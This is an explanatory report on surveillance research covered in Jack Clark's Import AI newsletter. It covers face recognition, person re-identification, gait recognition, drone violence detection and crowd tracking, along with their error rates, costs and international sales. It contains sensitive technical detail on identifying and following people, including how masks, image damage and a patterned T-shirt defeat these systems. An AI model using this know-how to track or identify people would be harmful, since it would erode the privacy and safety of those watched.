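# AI surveillance research in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI

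## What is Import AI, and what kinds of surveillance research does it cover?

Import AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written since August 2016. In a typical issue, Clark summarises about half a dozen recent papers, datasets and company announcements and gives his opinion of where each might lead. Some of the papers concern surveillance software that recognises faces, follows pedestrians through crowds, or scans drone footage for signs of violence.

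According to the newsletter's Substack page, Clark was a reporter who covered distributed systems (software that runs across many computers at once) for The Register, a technology news site, and then neural networks for Bloomberg. He left journalism in 2016 to become strategy and communications director at OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. When he announced the move, he promised to keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director, then co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. So for nearly the whole life of the newsletter, Clark has worked at a company with a stake in how people see AI. Clark (2026) acknowledged this in *Import AI 477* on 19 October, describing himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it, in his introduction to the text of a speech to the International Monetary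 Fund's meeting in Bangkok.

Clark describes the newsletter as weekly. Clark's first *Import AI* (2016) went out on 1 August 2016 and Clark's *Import AI 482* (2026) on 23 November 2026, an average of about nine issues every ten weeks. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) warned subscribers to expect a few gaps after the birth of a child. His biography gives the readership as 70,000 people a week. The figure is undated, but the same page lists appointments that ended in 2024, so it can't be much older than that.

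### The parts of an item

The item on CrowdTrack in *Import AI 419*, from July 2025, is typical of the newsletter's surveillance coverage. Clark starts with a plain headline, followed by a wisecrack between ellipses, "Turnkey authoritarianism via AI". He then reports that researchers at Fudan University in China have built a dataset and benchmark for following pedestrians in video. (A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, so that different teams can compare their systems on the same material.) In the next paragraph he describes the contents, 33 videos with more than 5,000 individual paths marked in them, and quotes the researchers on how they chose the footage. If a paper reports experiments, he usually adds a paragraph of results here. He then makes his own argument under the heading "Why this matters", which for CrowdTrack is that AI makes a police state cheaper to run. The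 item ends with links to the paper and the data.

This format puts facts and opinion close together, but they have different support. The dataset's creators reported the counts of videos and paths. The sentence about police states is Clark's own inference, and the annotated street videos contain no evidence about what policing costs.

Clark does not always put his opinions under the heading "Why this matters", so a search of the archive for that phrase would miss some of them. *Import AI 271* (October 2021) summarises a survey of methods for matching pedestrians across cameras. The item has no "Why this matters" section, but Clark calls the technology "one of the scarier applications of AI" in the opening lines. In *Import AI #98* (June 2018), he described a drone system for spotting violent behaviour in crowds and gave his opinion under "Responsibility". He regretted that the system's designers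 had not discussed what else people might do with it, and he wanted researchers to acknowledge that their work is "omni-use", his word for technology that serves many purposes, including harmful ones.

### Guest columns and fiction

Clark did not write everything in Import AI. The June 2018 issue has a section called "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe", in which van der Merwe, a reader who had offered to contribute, summarises India's national AI strategy. Clark edited the section lightly, gave van der Merwe all the credit and took any blame himself. Clark himself wrote the policy item directly above it, on Google's new AI principles, which include a promise not to pursue surveillance technology that violates "internationally accepted norms".

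The October 2021 issue introduced a similar experiment, "AI Ethics, with Abhishek Gupta". Gupta, of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, wrote about four properties that the US standards agency NIST had proposed for AI systems that explain their outputs. Clark edited this section too. Gupta's last paragraph has the heading "Why it matters", which differs by one word from the heading Clark uses, so readers could easily mistake Gupta's opinion for Clark's.

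Most issues then close with a very short story under the title "Tech Tales", and some of these stories involve surveillance. In the one that ends the CrowdTrack issue, a speaker tells a resistance movement to assume that a coming superintelligence is constantly watching them and can read their facial expressions. Clark adds a note on what inspired him. In the October 2021 story, developers point cameras at the pupils of cinema audiences to learn what frightens them. Such stories are fair evidence of what was on Clark's mind, but a line from one should not count as a forecast.

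### The range of papers, and the limits of a selection

The surveillance papers that Clark picks are of several sorts. Some present a working system, such as the violence-spotting drone. Others survey a field, or test how accurately face recognition works and for whom. A good many present datasets, because a system of this type learns from examples, and someone has to collect footage of people and mark who is who in it. That work is slow and raises obvious questions of consent. Some researchers therefore turn to synthetic data, meaning training images or video that come from a simulation or a generative model and not from a camera. (Staged footage is something else. The makers of the violence-spotting drone filmed volunteers pretending to attack one another, which is acting, but a real camera still recorded it.)

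Some of the research Clark covers is only loosely related to surveillance. In *Import AI 482* (November 2026), he covered a dataset that helps drones detect and identify other drones. The techniques overlap heavily with those for finding people in video, and Clark noted both military and civil applications, but the targets are machines. This report does not focus on work of that kind.

Surveillance is also a small part of the newsletter's coverage. Excluding guest sections and fiction, systems for watching people are the subject of one of six items in the June 2018 issue, two of six in October 2021, one of six in July 2025, and none of four in November 2026. These figures are only a rough guide to the proportions, since three of the four issues are discussed here because they contain such an item.

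No complete count of the surveillance items seems to exist. A reader once asked on Clark's site for a clickable index of past issues, and Clark answered that he would set one up soon. This account therefore draws on a selection of issues. The selection is enough to establish what Clark wrote about a given paper on a given date, but not how much of the newsletter went to surveillance, whether that share rose or fell over ten years, or whether Clark judged Chinese laboratories more harshly than Western ones. It also can't establish that Clark never raised some point, because he may have raised it in an issue outside the selection. Clark himself covered only the papers that struck him, out of a far larger literature, and companies and police forces do not publish everything they build.

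### From camera to match

Most of the systems in these papers perform some part of the same sequence of steps.

The first step is a detector, a model that takes a single frame of video, draws a box around each person in it, and gives each box a confidence score. The detector doesn't identify people, so if it finds forty people in one frame and forty in the next, nothing yet shows which boxes contain the same person.

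A tracker makes that connection. For each person already on record, it predicts where the box should be in the next frame from its recent position and speed. It then pairs the predictions with the new detections to minimize the total mismatch in distance and appearance. Doing this for several people or vehicles at once, while keeping each one's identity distinct, is called multi-object tracking. The typical failure is an identity switch, where the tracker swaps two people's labels, for example after they cross and one hides the other for half a second.

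Next, a neural network turns the image inside the box into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that works like a set of coordinates. During training the network sees pairs of images of the same person and pairs of images of different people, and the training procedure adjusts it until the first kind of pair lies close together and the second kind far apart. One common recipe uses three images at a time: an anchor *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. It penalises the network unless

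distance(*a*, *p*) + margin < distance(*a*, *n*).

After enough training, the network can embed people who were not in its training data. This makes the method useful for surveillance because an operator can add someone to a watchlist by storing one more embedding, without retraining the network.

Finally, the system measures how similar the new embedding is to each stored one and declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold that the operator sets. The system can wrongly match two different people, or it can miss someone who is in the store. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts as matches. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. No threshold removes both errors unless the embeddings separate people perfectly.

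Clark reported in the October 2021 issue that most systems still used separate components for separate stages, so the survey he covered listed a single model that handles every stage as a goal for future research.

### Faces, bodies and walks

What goes into the embedding determines what the system can do with it.

Face recognition matches a face in an image either to one claimed identity, as at a passport gate, or to a list of known people, as with a police watchlist. It needs a reasonably large, sharp picture of the face, taken from not too steep an angle. Unlike most of the other methods, it can identify somebody by name, even from a picture several years old, because faces change slowly and governments already hold named photographs of them.

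Person re-identification, or re-ID, has the narrower task of determining whether images from different cameras or different times show the same person. It usually relies on body shape and clothing, so it can work from behind and at distances where a face is only a few blurred pixels. It can match a man at a station entrance to the man on platform four ten minutes later, but naming him requires another source, such as a ticket record or a better camera. Because re-ID depends so heavily on clothing, it can lose track of someone who changes coats.

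Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. The system needs video of at least a few steps, from which it extracts the changing outline of the body or the movement of the joints. It still works when someone wears a mask, and a new coat affects it less than it affects re-ID, though a heavy bag, different shoes or a new camera angle can alter the measurement. It also needs an earlier recording of the same person walking, and such recordings are rarer than passport photos.

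In a passage Clark quoted, the CrowdTrack researchers said they deliberately filmed on building sites for their dataset. Helmets and identical workwear make faces and clothes much less informative there, which leaves gait and body shape as the main cues.

### What an accuracy figure means in a crowd

Accuracy figures for these systems can mislead when the crowd is large. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

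Suppose a face recognition system has a false match rate of one in a million and the police load a watchlist of 1,000 people. Each passer-by then goes through 1,000 comparisons. If *f* is the false match rate, *N* is the length of the list and errors are independent of one another, the chance that an innocent passer-by triggers at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is roughly *N* × *f* when *f* is this small.

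The system's false positive rate is 0.1%, so in a station that 50,000 people walk through each day, it would wrongly flag about 50 of them.

If ten people on the list pass through that day and the system catches nine, the operators receive about 59 alerts, of which nine are right. The system correctly clears 99.9% of the innocent people, but about 85% of its alerts are wrong because the innocent outnumber the wanted by thousands to one. A watchlist ten times as long would produce about 500 false alarms a day at the same threshold. The operators could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more wanted people.

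The assumption that errors are independent is also generous. A commuter who resembles someone on the watchlist may set off the alarm every morning, and a camera in poor light will make more than its share of mistakes. A benchmark score isn't enough to predict how reliable the alarms will be, because that depends on how long the watchlist is, how many people walk past, and how few of them are on the list.

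## How well could the systems in these papers identify and follow people?

In July 2025, in issue 419, Clark wrote that AI could do "most forms of video surveillance" but still had trouble following several people through fast-moving crowds. The papers he had covered since 2017 mostly support this, though their high scores come from good pictures. Similar systems did far worse when a mask covered the face, when fog or blur spoiled the image, or when they were tested on cameras not used in training. The face and re-ID results below are from 2017 to 2022, so they show what research teams could do then, which may be well short of what a commercial system can do now.

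### Faces

The 2017 item, in issue 58, was about recognising people in disguise, and Clark had protesters in mind. *Disguised Face Identification (DFI) with Facial KeyPoints using Spatial Fusion Convolutional Network* (Singh, Reddy and colleagues, 2017) describes two sets of 2,000 photographs, one with simple backgrounds and one with cluttered ones. They show 25 people aged 18 to 30 in ten disguises, from sunglasses alone to a cap, glasses and scarf together.

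Their system works from the geometry of the face. A neural network estimates the position of 14 points: ten around the eyes and eyebrows, one on the nose and three on the lips. The software joins the points into a star centred on the nose and measures the angles. To compare a disguised face with an ordinary photograph, it adds up the differences,

τ = Σ |θᵢ − φᵢ|,

where θᵢ is an angle in the disguised face and φᵢ is the corresponding angle in the photograph. The photograph with the smallest total is the match.

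In each test, the system had to choose which of five photographs showed the right person, so guessing would score 20%. With simple backgrounds, it chose correctly 90% of the time when the disguise was a cap, 77% when it was a scarf, and 55% when it was a cap, glasses and scarf. Cluttered backgrounds cut the last figure to 43%. Clark quoted the 55% and the 43%, but he did not mention that the system had only five photographs to choose from.

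A police list would have many more than five people on it. If each wrong photograph had the same independent chance of beating the right one, a system that succeeds 55% of the time against four wrong photographs would succeed about 6% of the time against nineteen. Real errors are not independent, so the true decline would probably be gentler, but the system was still far from able to identify a stranger in a march. Clark reached a similar conclusion based on the size of the dataset. He told readers not to put down their protest wear just yet, and guessed that protesters might one day switch from scarves to rigid masks.

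Face datasets had become far larger by May 2022, when Clark covered WebFace260M in *Import AI 294*. To build it, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022) started with a list of four million celebrity names, mostly from IMDB, and downloaded up to 200 pictures of each person from Google's image search. This produced 260 million faces, but a large share belonged to someone other than the person named. Checking them by hand was hardly possible, since an earlier team had needed 50 people working for a month to sort 1.7 million images.

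Zhu and colleagues cleaned the pictures using a face recognition model that turned each face into an embedding of 512 numbers. For each name, the software grouped embeddings that were close together, kept the largest group and discarded the rest, on the assumption that the most common face in a search is the right one. It also merged names whose average embeddings were nearly identical. The team then trained a new model on the cleaned pictures and used it to clean the original 260 million again, more accurately. After three rounds and the removal of duplicates, they had 42 million images of 2 million people, and they estimated that fewer than 10% were still wrong. A fourth round brought no further gain.

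Zhu and colleagues trained the same network on the new set and on an older public set of 5.8 million images, then tested both versions on photographs of 2,478 celebrities. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the version trained on the older data missed 9.88% of true matches, while the version trained on the new data missed 2.98%.

The team ran the tests on a single processor core, under time limits. The 2.98% result came from a network that ran within half a second, the limit they chose to represent a local surveillance system. Only small networks could meet the limit for mobile devices, a tenth of a second, and the best of those missed 12.41%.

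Picture quality had an even larger effect. The team entered a larger network in a NIST evaluation, where it placed third of 430 entries. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the network missed 0.27% of matching mugshots, and 0.28% when the two pictures were taken at least twelve years apart. On NIST's "wild" photographs, which were taken under looser conditions, it missed 3.03%, about eleven times the mugshot rate.

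That false match rate is also too high for the busy station in the earlier example, where it would produce about 500 false alarms a day instead of 50. NIST used a stricter rate of one in a million for photographs from border crossings, and the system missed only 0.88% of true matches. But travellers at a border stand still and face the camera, unlike commuters crossing a concourse.

Masks remained a serious obstacle. Zhu and colleagues collected 3,211 pictures of 862 celebrities wearing real masks and compared each with ordinary photographs. The network that had missed 2.98% of uncovered faces missed 47% of the masked ones. After the team drew artificial masks on the training pictures and retrained the network, it missed 34%. The 55% from 2017 can't be used to show that little had improved, because the newer test was far harder. Singh and colleagues asked their system to choose among five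 people, while Zhu and colleagues allowed theirs one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

Error rates also differed by gender and race. A network trained on a tenth of the cleaned data missed 8.9% of true matches between pictures of men and 17.1% between pictures of women. It also missed more matches between East Asian faces than between white or African ones. Training on a sample balanced by race and gender narrowed the gender gap, lowering the rates to 8.3% for men and 13.3% for women.

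In issue 271 (October 2021), Clark had reported a more reassuring finding from researchers at several US universities, who compared people, academic models and commercial services. The commercial services were so accurate that the researchers could not measure any major differences by race or gender. Microsoft's service, slightly less accurate than those of Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii, did favour men more noticeably. When a system makes very few errors, there are few to compare between groups, so an easy test can hide a bias that lower-quality pictures would expose.

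### Bodies and clothing

The same October 2021 issue covered *Deep learning-based person re-identification methods* (Ming, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of several years of re-ID research and the datasets behind it. A typical dataset, Market-1501, holds images of 1,501 people from six cameras outside a supermarket at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Researchers usually score re-ID systems by rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top result from a gallery of stored images shows the right person. The best method in the survey's comparison on MARS, a video dataset, reached 91.4%.

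Clark took five open problems from the survey. Researchers needed to make better use of movement over time, build bigger datasets, depend less on hand-labelled images, cope with poor image quality, and combine finding people and matching them in one system. The survey's revised text has seven research directions, of which only the labelling problem and the combined system clearly correspond to Clark's list. The others are:

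- matching across different kinds of data, such as daylight video, infrared images and written descriptions;
- adapting a model to cameras it has not seen before;
- using the three-dimensional shape of the body;
- searching large galleries faster;
- training without collecting everyone's images in one place.

Researchers are interested in body shape because re-ID depends on clothing, and so has trouble when people change clothes or strangers dress alike. Ming and colleagues noted that most of the earlier datasets cover a single scene over a short time, so the people in them have little chance to change clothes. High scores on this data therefore partly reflect how well a system recognises clothing.

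Researchers quickly got better at adapting systems to new cameras. Ming and colleagues compared methods that do this with generative models. When the training images came from Duke University and the test images from the Tsinghua supermarket, rank-1 accuracy rose from 38.6% for a 2018 method to 90.5% for one from 2021. However, the images from both places were fairly clean, and accuracy turned out to depend heavily on that.

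In *Benchmarks for Corruption Invariant Person Re-identification*, Chen, Wang and Zheng (2021) tested 21 published re-identification (re-ID) methods on digitally damaged images. Clark covered the paper in *Import AI 273* in November 2021. The researchers damaged the test images from five re-ID datasets in 20 ways, including rain, fog, motion blur, loss of contrast and heavy compression, each at five strengths. The table gives rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 for four systems. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, SBS is a strong conventional re-ID system, TransReID uses the transformer design, and CIL is the system Chen and colleagues built to withstand such damage.

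| System | Clean images | Search image damaged | Gallery damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 30.5% | 77.2% | 27.3% |
| SBS | 95.9% | 42.1% | 83.1% | 34.1% |
| TransReID | 95.1% | 58.0% | 88.6% | 52.8% |
| CIL | 93.4% | 62.3% | 85.5% | 55.6% |

On clean images, the four systems score within three percentage points of one another, with SBS the highest. When the images on both sides of the comparison are damaged, the best system is right twice as often as the worst, and SBS comes third.

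One reason is that clean scores had almost reached their ceiling, so the small remaining differences meant little. Another is that some training methods raise one score but lower the other. Many re-ID teams use random erasing, which covers a rectangle in each training image with random pixels. It raises clean scores, but Chen and colleagues found that the more often they applied it, the worse the system did on damaged images. They think it stops the network from learning the small local details that remain visible when the rest of the picture is poor.

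A third reason is that many re-ID networks rescale their embeddings with a layer that relies on averages from the training images, and those averages fit foggy or low-contrast images poorly. When the team took the embedding from before that layer, accuracy in one test fell from 94.5% to 91.7% on clean images but rose from 39.9% to 42.4% on damaged ones. Damage to colour and contrast was especially harmful, as one would expect of a method that depends so much on clothing.

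The test is in some ways harsher than conditions on a real street. Each image received its own random type of damage, so the software might compare a snowy picture with a pixelated one, whereas rain affects a series of pictures from the same camera in similar ways. Mild damage also did much less harm than severe damage, with CIL scoring 80.8% at the lowest strength and 30.1% at the highest.

Even so, scores on the damaged images were better at predicting how systems would perform on another dataset. Chen and colleagues trained systems on Market-1501 and tested them on MSMT17, a larger dataset from 15 cameras on a campus. Accuracy on MSMT17 correlated at 0.97 with the score on damaged Market-1501 images, but at only 0.22 with the score on clean ones. This comes from one pair of datasets, but it suggests that a police force buying a re-ID system would learn more from its score on damaged images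 than from its score on clean ones.

### Walks

Gait researchers were short of recordings of many people walking, each filmed from many angles, because these are expensive to make. In *Import AI 252* (2021), Clark described how a team at Zhejiang University in China simulated the walkers instead. In *VersatileGait*, Zhang, Dou and colleagues (2021) produced more than a million sequences showing 10,000 artificial people. They generated the bodies with a free program called MakeHuman, applied 100 walking animations from an online library to them in the game engine Unity3D, and captured each walker from 44 views.

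Simulated people can help a system recognise real ones because the system receives a silhouette, the outline of the body, for each frame. A silhouette leaves out the skin, fabric and lighting that tend to make computer-generated people look artificial. *VersatileGait* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, also describes gait as better suited to simulation than tasks that need colour images.

The simulator also labels each walker automatically. A network can train on thousands of examples of one person seen from the front, the side and above, and learn which changes in the outline come from the camera angle and which come from the person. Researchers can then combine the simulated data with a smaller set of real recordings. The simulated walkers are used only to teach the network what to measure, not as people to identify.

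Clark reported that systems trained with the synthetic data worked on real people, but he gave no figure for the improvement. The method may also be limited because the characters shared 100 animations, whereas ten thousand real people would each walk differently. A network could learn to tell many of the characters apart by build alone, which is useful but not quite the same as recognising a walk.

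### Drones and crowds

"Eye in the Sky", the drone system in issue 98 (June 2018), aimed only to spot violence, not to identify who was responsible. Like the disguised-face team, its designers came from the University of Cambridge, India's National Institute of Technology and the Indian Institute of Science. They used a consumer drone to record about 2,000 images of volunteers acting out five kinds of attack: punching, kicking, strangling, shooting and stabbing. According to Clark, the system classified some of these with more than 90% accuracy.

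Clark granted that the system "works", but put the word in quotation marks. He thought the volunteers were overacting and that their performances had little to do with real violence. His doubt seems justified, because a classifier trained on exaggerated punches may learn to detect the exaggeration, and then miss a quick shove or raise the alarm at people dancing. The researchers planned to try the system at a music festival in India later that month. That would have been a much better test than the staged images, since many people at a festival wave their arms without being violent.

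*CrowdTrack* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the dataset that prompted Clark's July 2025 verdict and his remark about authoritarianism, avoids this problem by using unstaged footage. It has more than 700,000 annotations on about 40,000 frames of video. If each annotation marks one person in one frame, the average frame has about 17 people to follow, and the average path lasts around 140 frames. That gives a tracking system many chances to swap two people's labels when they cross.

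Fu and colleagues explain that existing trackers rely mainly on motion or appearance. Predictions based on recent speed go wrong when someone stops or turns behind another person, and appearance is little help with the identically dressed workers in the building-site footage. Similar clothing was on the list of unsolved re-ID problems in 2021, and four years later it was still hard enough that researchers built a benchmark around it.

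Clark gave no tracker scores for CrowdTrack, and a single score would need some care in any case, because finding people and keeping track of them are separate skills. A common measure called HOTA combines the two, in simplified form, as

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy),

where association accuracy is a measure of how consistently the tracker keeps the same label on the same person. To take hypothetical numbers, a tracker with 0.9 for detection and 0.4 for association would score 0.6. It would be good at counting a crowd and poor at following anyone through it.

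Detection can fail too. In 2019, Clark reported in *Import AI 171* on a T-shirt with a printed pattern that fooled two common detectors 65% and 79% of the time, though it did less well against several detectors working together. People in ordinary crowds also block the camera's view of one another. Researchers were still working on this in November 2026, when *GateTrace*, which cites CrowdTrack, examined where crossings in a crowd go missing because of it.

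## Why did Clark expect surveillance to become cheap, and has it spread?

In issue 271 (October 2021), Clark called re-identification (re-ID) scary because it "enables low-cost surveillance" through the CCTV cameras that had already spread around the world. A city that has paid for its cameras needs only software to turn separate recordings into a trail of one person's movements. In issue 294 (May 2022), Clark treated the WebFace260M face dataset as a sign of what anyone planning and budgeting for surveillance of a population could get "off the shelf". In issue 419 (July 2025), he described what he called "scalable authoritarianism". AI makes large-scale surveillance "much, much cheaper", he wrote, so a government could afford the police state that twentieth-century dictators wanted but could never fully fund.

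Besides cameras, a surveillance system needs labelled data, computing and labour. A developer pays for the data once and can then sell the software to many customers, but computing and labour costs grow with every camera.

### Labelled data

In issue 109 (August 2018), Clark covered work by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese internet company Tencent on software that steers a moving camera to keep one person in view. To avoid labelling video by hand, they trained the software in two simulated worlds, one based on the shooting game Doom and the other built in the Unreal game engine. The software tried out movements and earned a reward for keeping its target in the middle of the picture at a steady distance. The simulator stores the target's exact position, so it can calculate the reward without anyone labelling footage.

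Software trained this way may learn the quirks of the game instead of the task. To prevent this, the researchers varied the textures in the simulation and the target's speed and path, a technique called domain randomisation. They then installed the tracker on a small wheeled robot with a camera about 80 centimetres off the ground. It usually managed to follow a person along a set route, both in a room with a reflective glass wall and on a cluttered rooftop, though it did better indoors. Following a stranger through a crowd would be much harder. Training the tracker in simulation avoided the need to label data for it, but the robot still relied on an existing detector, YOLOv3, to find the person first, and YOLOv3 had learned from real photographs labelled by people.

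The same issue covered a re-ID system from Queen Mary University of London and a startup, Vision Semantics, that learned from video without identity labels. It first treated successive frames of a person on one camera as the same individual. It then linked tracks from different cameras when each was the other's closest match, and learned from those links as they accumulated. The method came first or second on all three datasets in Clark's summary. Clark called such systems "essential inputs to a digital surveillance state".

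Amazon had a commercial reason to want cheap data. In June 2020, Clark, in *Import AI 201*, described work by the team behind Amazon Go, the company's shops without checkouts. The team wanted images of several people interacting, with every pixel labelled according to what it showed. They got them in three steps:

1. They trained a labelling model on computer-generated people and ran it on real images.
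2. They trained a second model to do the reverse, turning a map of labels into a realistic picture.
3. They fed that model artificial label maps and used the resulting pictures, whose labels they already had, to train a new labelling model for real images.

Clark's verdict on whether this worked was "Kind of". The pictures resembled real data more closely than those from other methods, but that doesn't show the method saves money, and he gave no costs. He expected simulators to turn small amounts of real footage into large datasets, which "could ultimately lead to a reduction in the cost for surveillance technologies". He added that it might also mean lower prices for Amazon's shoppers.

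### Computing

The evidence on computing is more direct. In issue 92 (spring 2018), Clark reported on MobileFaceNet, a face recognition network from a team of Chinese researchers. It has about a million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. At four bytes each, they take up about 4 megabytes, less than many phone photos. The network processed a face in 24 milliseconds on a Qualcomm Snapdragon 820 phone chip.

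Part of the gain came from a change near the end of the network. Many image networks average their measurements over the whole picture, but MobileFaceNet learns how much weight to give each position. This suits faces because the eyes and nose appear in roughly the same place each time. MobileFaceNet scored 99.28% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person. ShuffleNet, another compact network, scored 98.70% with more parameters.

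An error rate of 0.72% is small for unlocking a phone but large for a watchlist. If false matches occurred at that rate, a system checking faces against a list of 1,000 people would flag nearly every passer-by. An operator would have to set a much stricter threshold and accept more misses. Misses were a particular weakness of the phone-sized networks in the later WebFace260M tests.

Clark expected smaller models to make AI easier to deploy widely, and camera makers did start building it into their products. In *Import AI 205* (July 2020), he covered a line of cameras from Hikvision, the Chinese surveillance company, with built-in face recognition, number-plate reading, queue monitoring and hard-hat counting on building sites. He imagined a "surveillance operating system" that would join such products together, and thought Hikvision was already working towards one. His source was a company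 announcement, which shows that these functions were on sale but not how well they worked.

### Labour

Clark gave no figure for the saving on staff, but a rough sum indicates its possible size. Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras and wants people to watch every feed around the clock. Assume that one person can watch 20 screens, works 1,800 hours a year and costs $40,000 a year to employ. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the city needs

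(1,000 ÷ 20) × 8,760 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 243 people,

at a cost of about $9.7 million.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) estimated that analysing video with Google's Gemini model costs roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. At that rate, analysing footage from 1,000 cameras around the clock would cost $876,000 a year. People would still have to check the alerts. Ten stations like the one in the earlier watchlist example would produce about 500 false alarms a day. If each took five minutes to check, the city would need about eight staff, at a further $338,000 a year. The total would be $1.2 million a year, an eighth of the cost of human watchers.

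The human side of this sum is assumption, and the answer moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumptions | Human watchers | Software and alert checkers |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $9.7 million | $1.2 million |
| Each person watches 100 screens | $1.9 million | $1.2 million |
| Staff cost $8,000 a year | $1.9 million | $0.9 million |
| 5,000 alerts a day | $9.7 million | $4.3 million |

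Software is cheaper in every row, but where wages are low it only halves the cost, and many false alarms can cancel much of the saving. The Gemini price is only a stand-in, since it is for a general description of a video, not a search against a watchlist.

In practice, hardly any city would hire 243 people to watch screens. Most footage goes unwatched, and the main effect of cheap software is probably that a person or a program will look at it. This fits Clark's point about surveillance that dictators could never fully fund. But a police state also pays for informers, arrests and prisons, and cheaper surveillance does little to reduce those costs.

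### Is the research mainly Chinese, and is it growing?

Many of the surveillance papers in Import AI come from Chinese laboratories, so a regular reader could conclude that China dominates a fast-growing field. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined this using a much larger set of papers. The study used a language model to find the research tasks named in the titles and abstracts of English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, then counted the papers on six tasks: face recognition, re-ID, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition.

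About 14,000 of 260,000 papers, or 5.5%, concerned at least one of these tasks. The share stayed fairly stable because surveillance research and the rest of computer vision were both growing quickly. Chinese research was not unusually focused on surveillance. In 2019, surveillance tasks made up 6% of China's vision papers, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China published more than a third of the world's surveillance papers largely because it published more than a third of all vision papers.

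Re-ID is the exception, with output rising from 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019 and Chinese institutions producing 56% of the five-year total. A reader who knew the field mainly through re-ID papers would therefore have misjudged surveillance research as a whole. The national counts also overlap, since 525 of the 1,894 surveillance papers with an American affiliation also had a Chinese one. The study probably understates China's share because it leaves out papers in Chinese, and it does not cover the years since 2019.

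Counting surveillance papers may also miss much of the research that improves surveillance. Acharya and colleagues noted that in the most cited re-ID paper of 2019, most of the progress seemed to come from general methods for training neural networks, not methods specific to re-ID. More recently, Wrobel (2026) found in *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets* that training on re-ID datasets did not improve tracking over a general pretrained model. For tracking, at least, the important input may be a general image model that nobody built for surveillance, which complicates Clark's view that public datasets are what make surveillance cheap.

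*Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) studied image-search models of a kind that police could use to find every appearance of a particular car or bag in a pile of footage. The researchers trained the models on two versions of a video dataset, one with about 1,800 people in it and one with every person removed, and kept the number of images nearly equal. They then tested how well the models could find people, using mean average precision, which is high when all the correct images rank near the top.

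The best model trained without images of people scored 87.2%, against 89.7% with them. On two benchmarks of low-resolution surveillance images, the models trained without people scored only about 22% to 35%. These models had already learned from other image collections, which may well have included people, so the team also trained one of them, CLIP, from scratch. Without people in its training data, it still scored 78.4% on the video dataset, but no more than 20% on the surveillance images. A model trained to tell one suitcase from another apparently learns enough about colour, shape and texture to tell people apart in decent video, but not reliably in poor CCTV footage.

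Nguyen and colleagues tried two remedies. They left anything a detector labelled as a person out of the searchable index, and they trained the model to place images of people far apart, even images of the same person. Together these cut the score for finding people in the video dataset to 1.7%, while the score for other objects fell from 89.9% to 82.0%. On one of the surveillance benchmarks, however, the training worked less well when searches used only part of an image. It cut the score for whole-person searches to 0.6%, but searching with only the middle part of each image raised the score to 6.1%.

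### Sales to governments

Cheaper components do not prove that anyone buys the surveillance systems built from them. The best evidence on states comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They started with the sources behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, then searched company websites and news reports for more deals. Software extracted the details and a person checked each one. The researchers found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, with China as the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215.

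Raw counts can mislead because some countries trade more of everything. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether each pair of countries traded in surveillance AI at all, and compared that with trade in other advanced technologies. In simplified form, their equation is

trade = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls,

where "China" is 1 if the exporter is China and "AI" is 1 if the product is surveillance AI. The controls include distance and the size of both economies. The important term is β₃, which measures how much more China leans towards surveillance AI than other exporters do. It came to 47 percentage points, well above the figure for any other country.

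Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI in total, averaging 18.2 deals per country against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies, partly because they are richer. But relative to China's other technology exports, and after adjusting for wealth and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI. There was no such difference for American exports.

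Using a database of news reports, the researchers also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance by 7 to 10 percentage points, with standard errors about half that size. They found no similar pattern in mature democracies, for American surveillance AI or for other technologies pooled together, but they did find one for Chinese arms sales.

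These are publicly announced deals, so secret purchases are missing, and an announcement doesn't show whether the buyer used the system. The category is also loosely defined. It includes security that the German company Bosch provided for a bridge in China, and an Israeli product that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets. Beraja and colleagues also did not test price, which is the most important limitation for Clark's argument. They had contract values for only about 5% of deals, with a median of $22.5 million for Chinese exports and $21.5 million for the rest, and could not tell how much equipment the money bought.

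### A product for police departments

American police have bought a product much closer to the systems in the re-ID papers. Track, made by the video analytics company Veritone, had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025). It searches for people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, then assembles a timeline of one person's movements across videos. The footage can come from body cameras, drones, YouTube or a resident's doorbell camera. In May 2025 Track worked only on recorded video, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said a live version was less than a year away.

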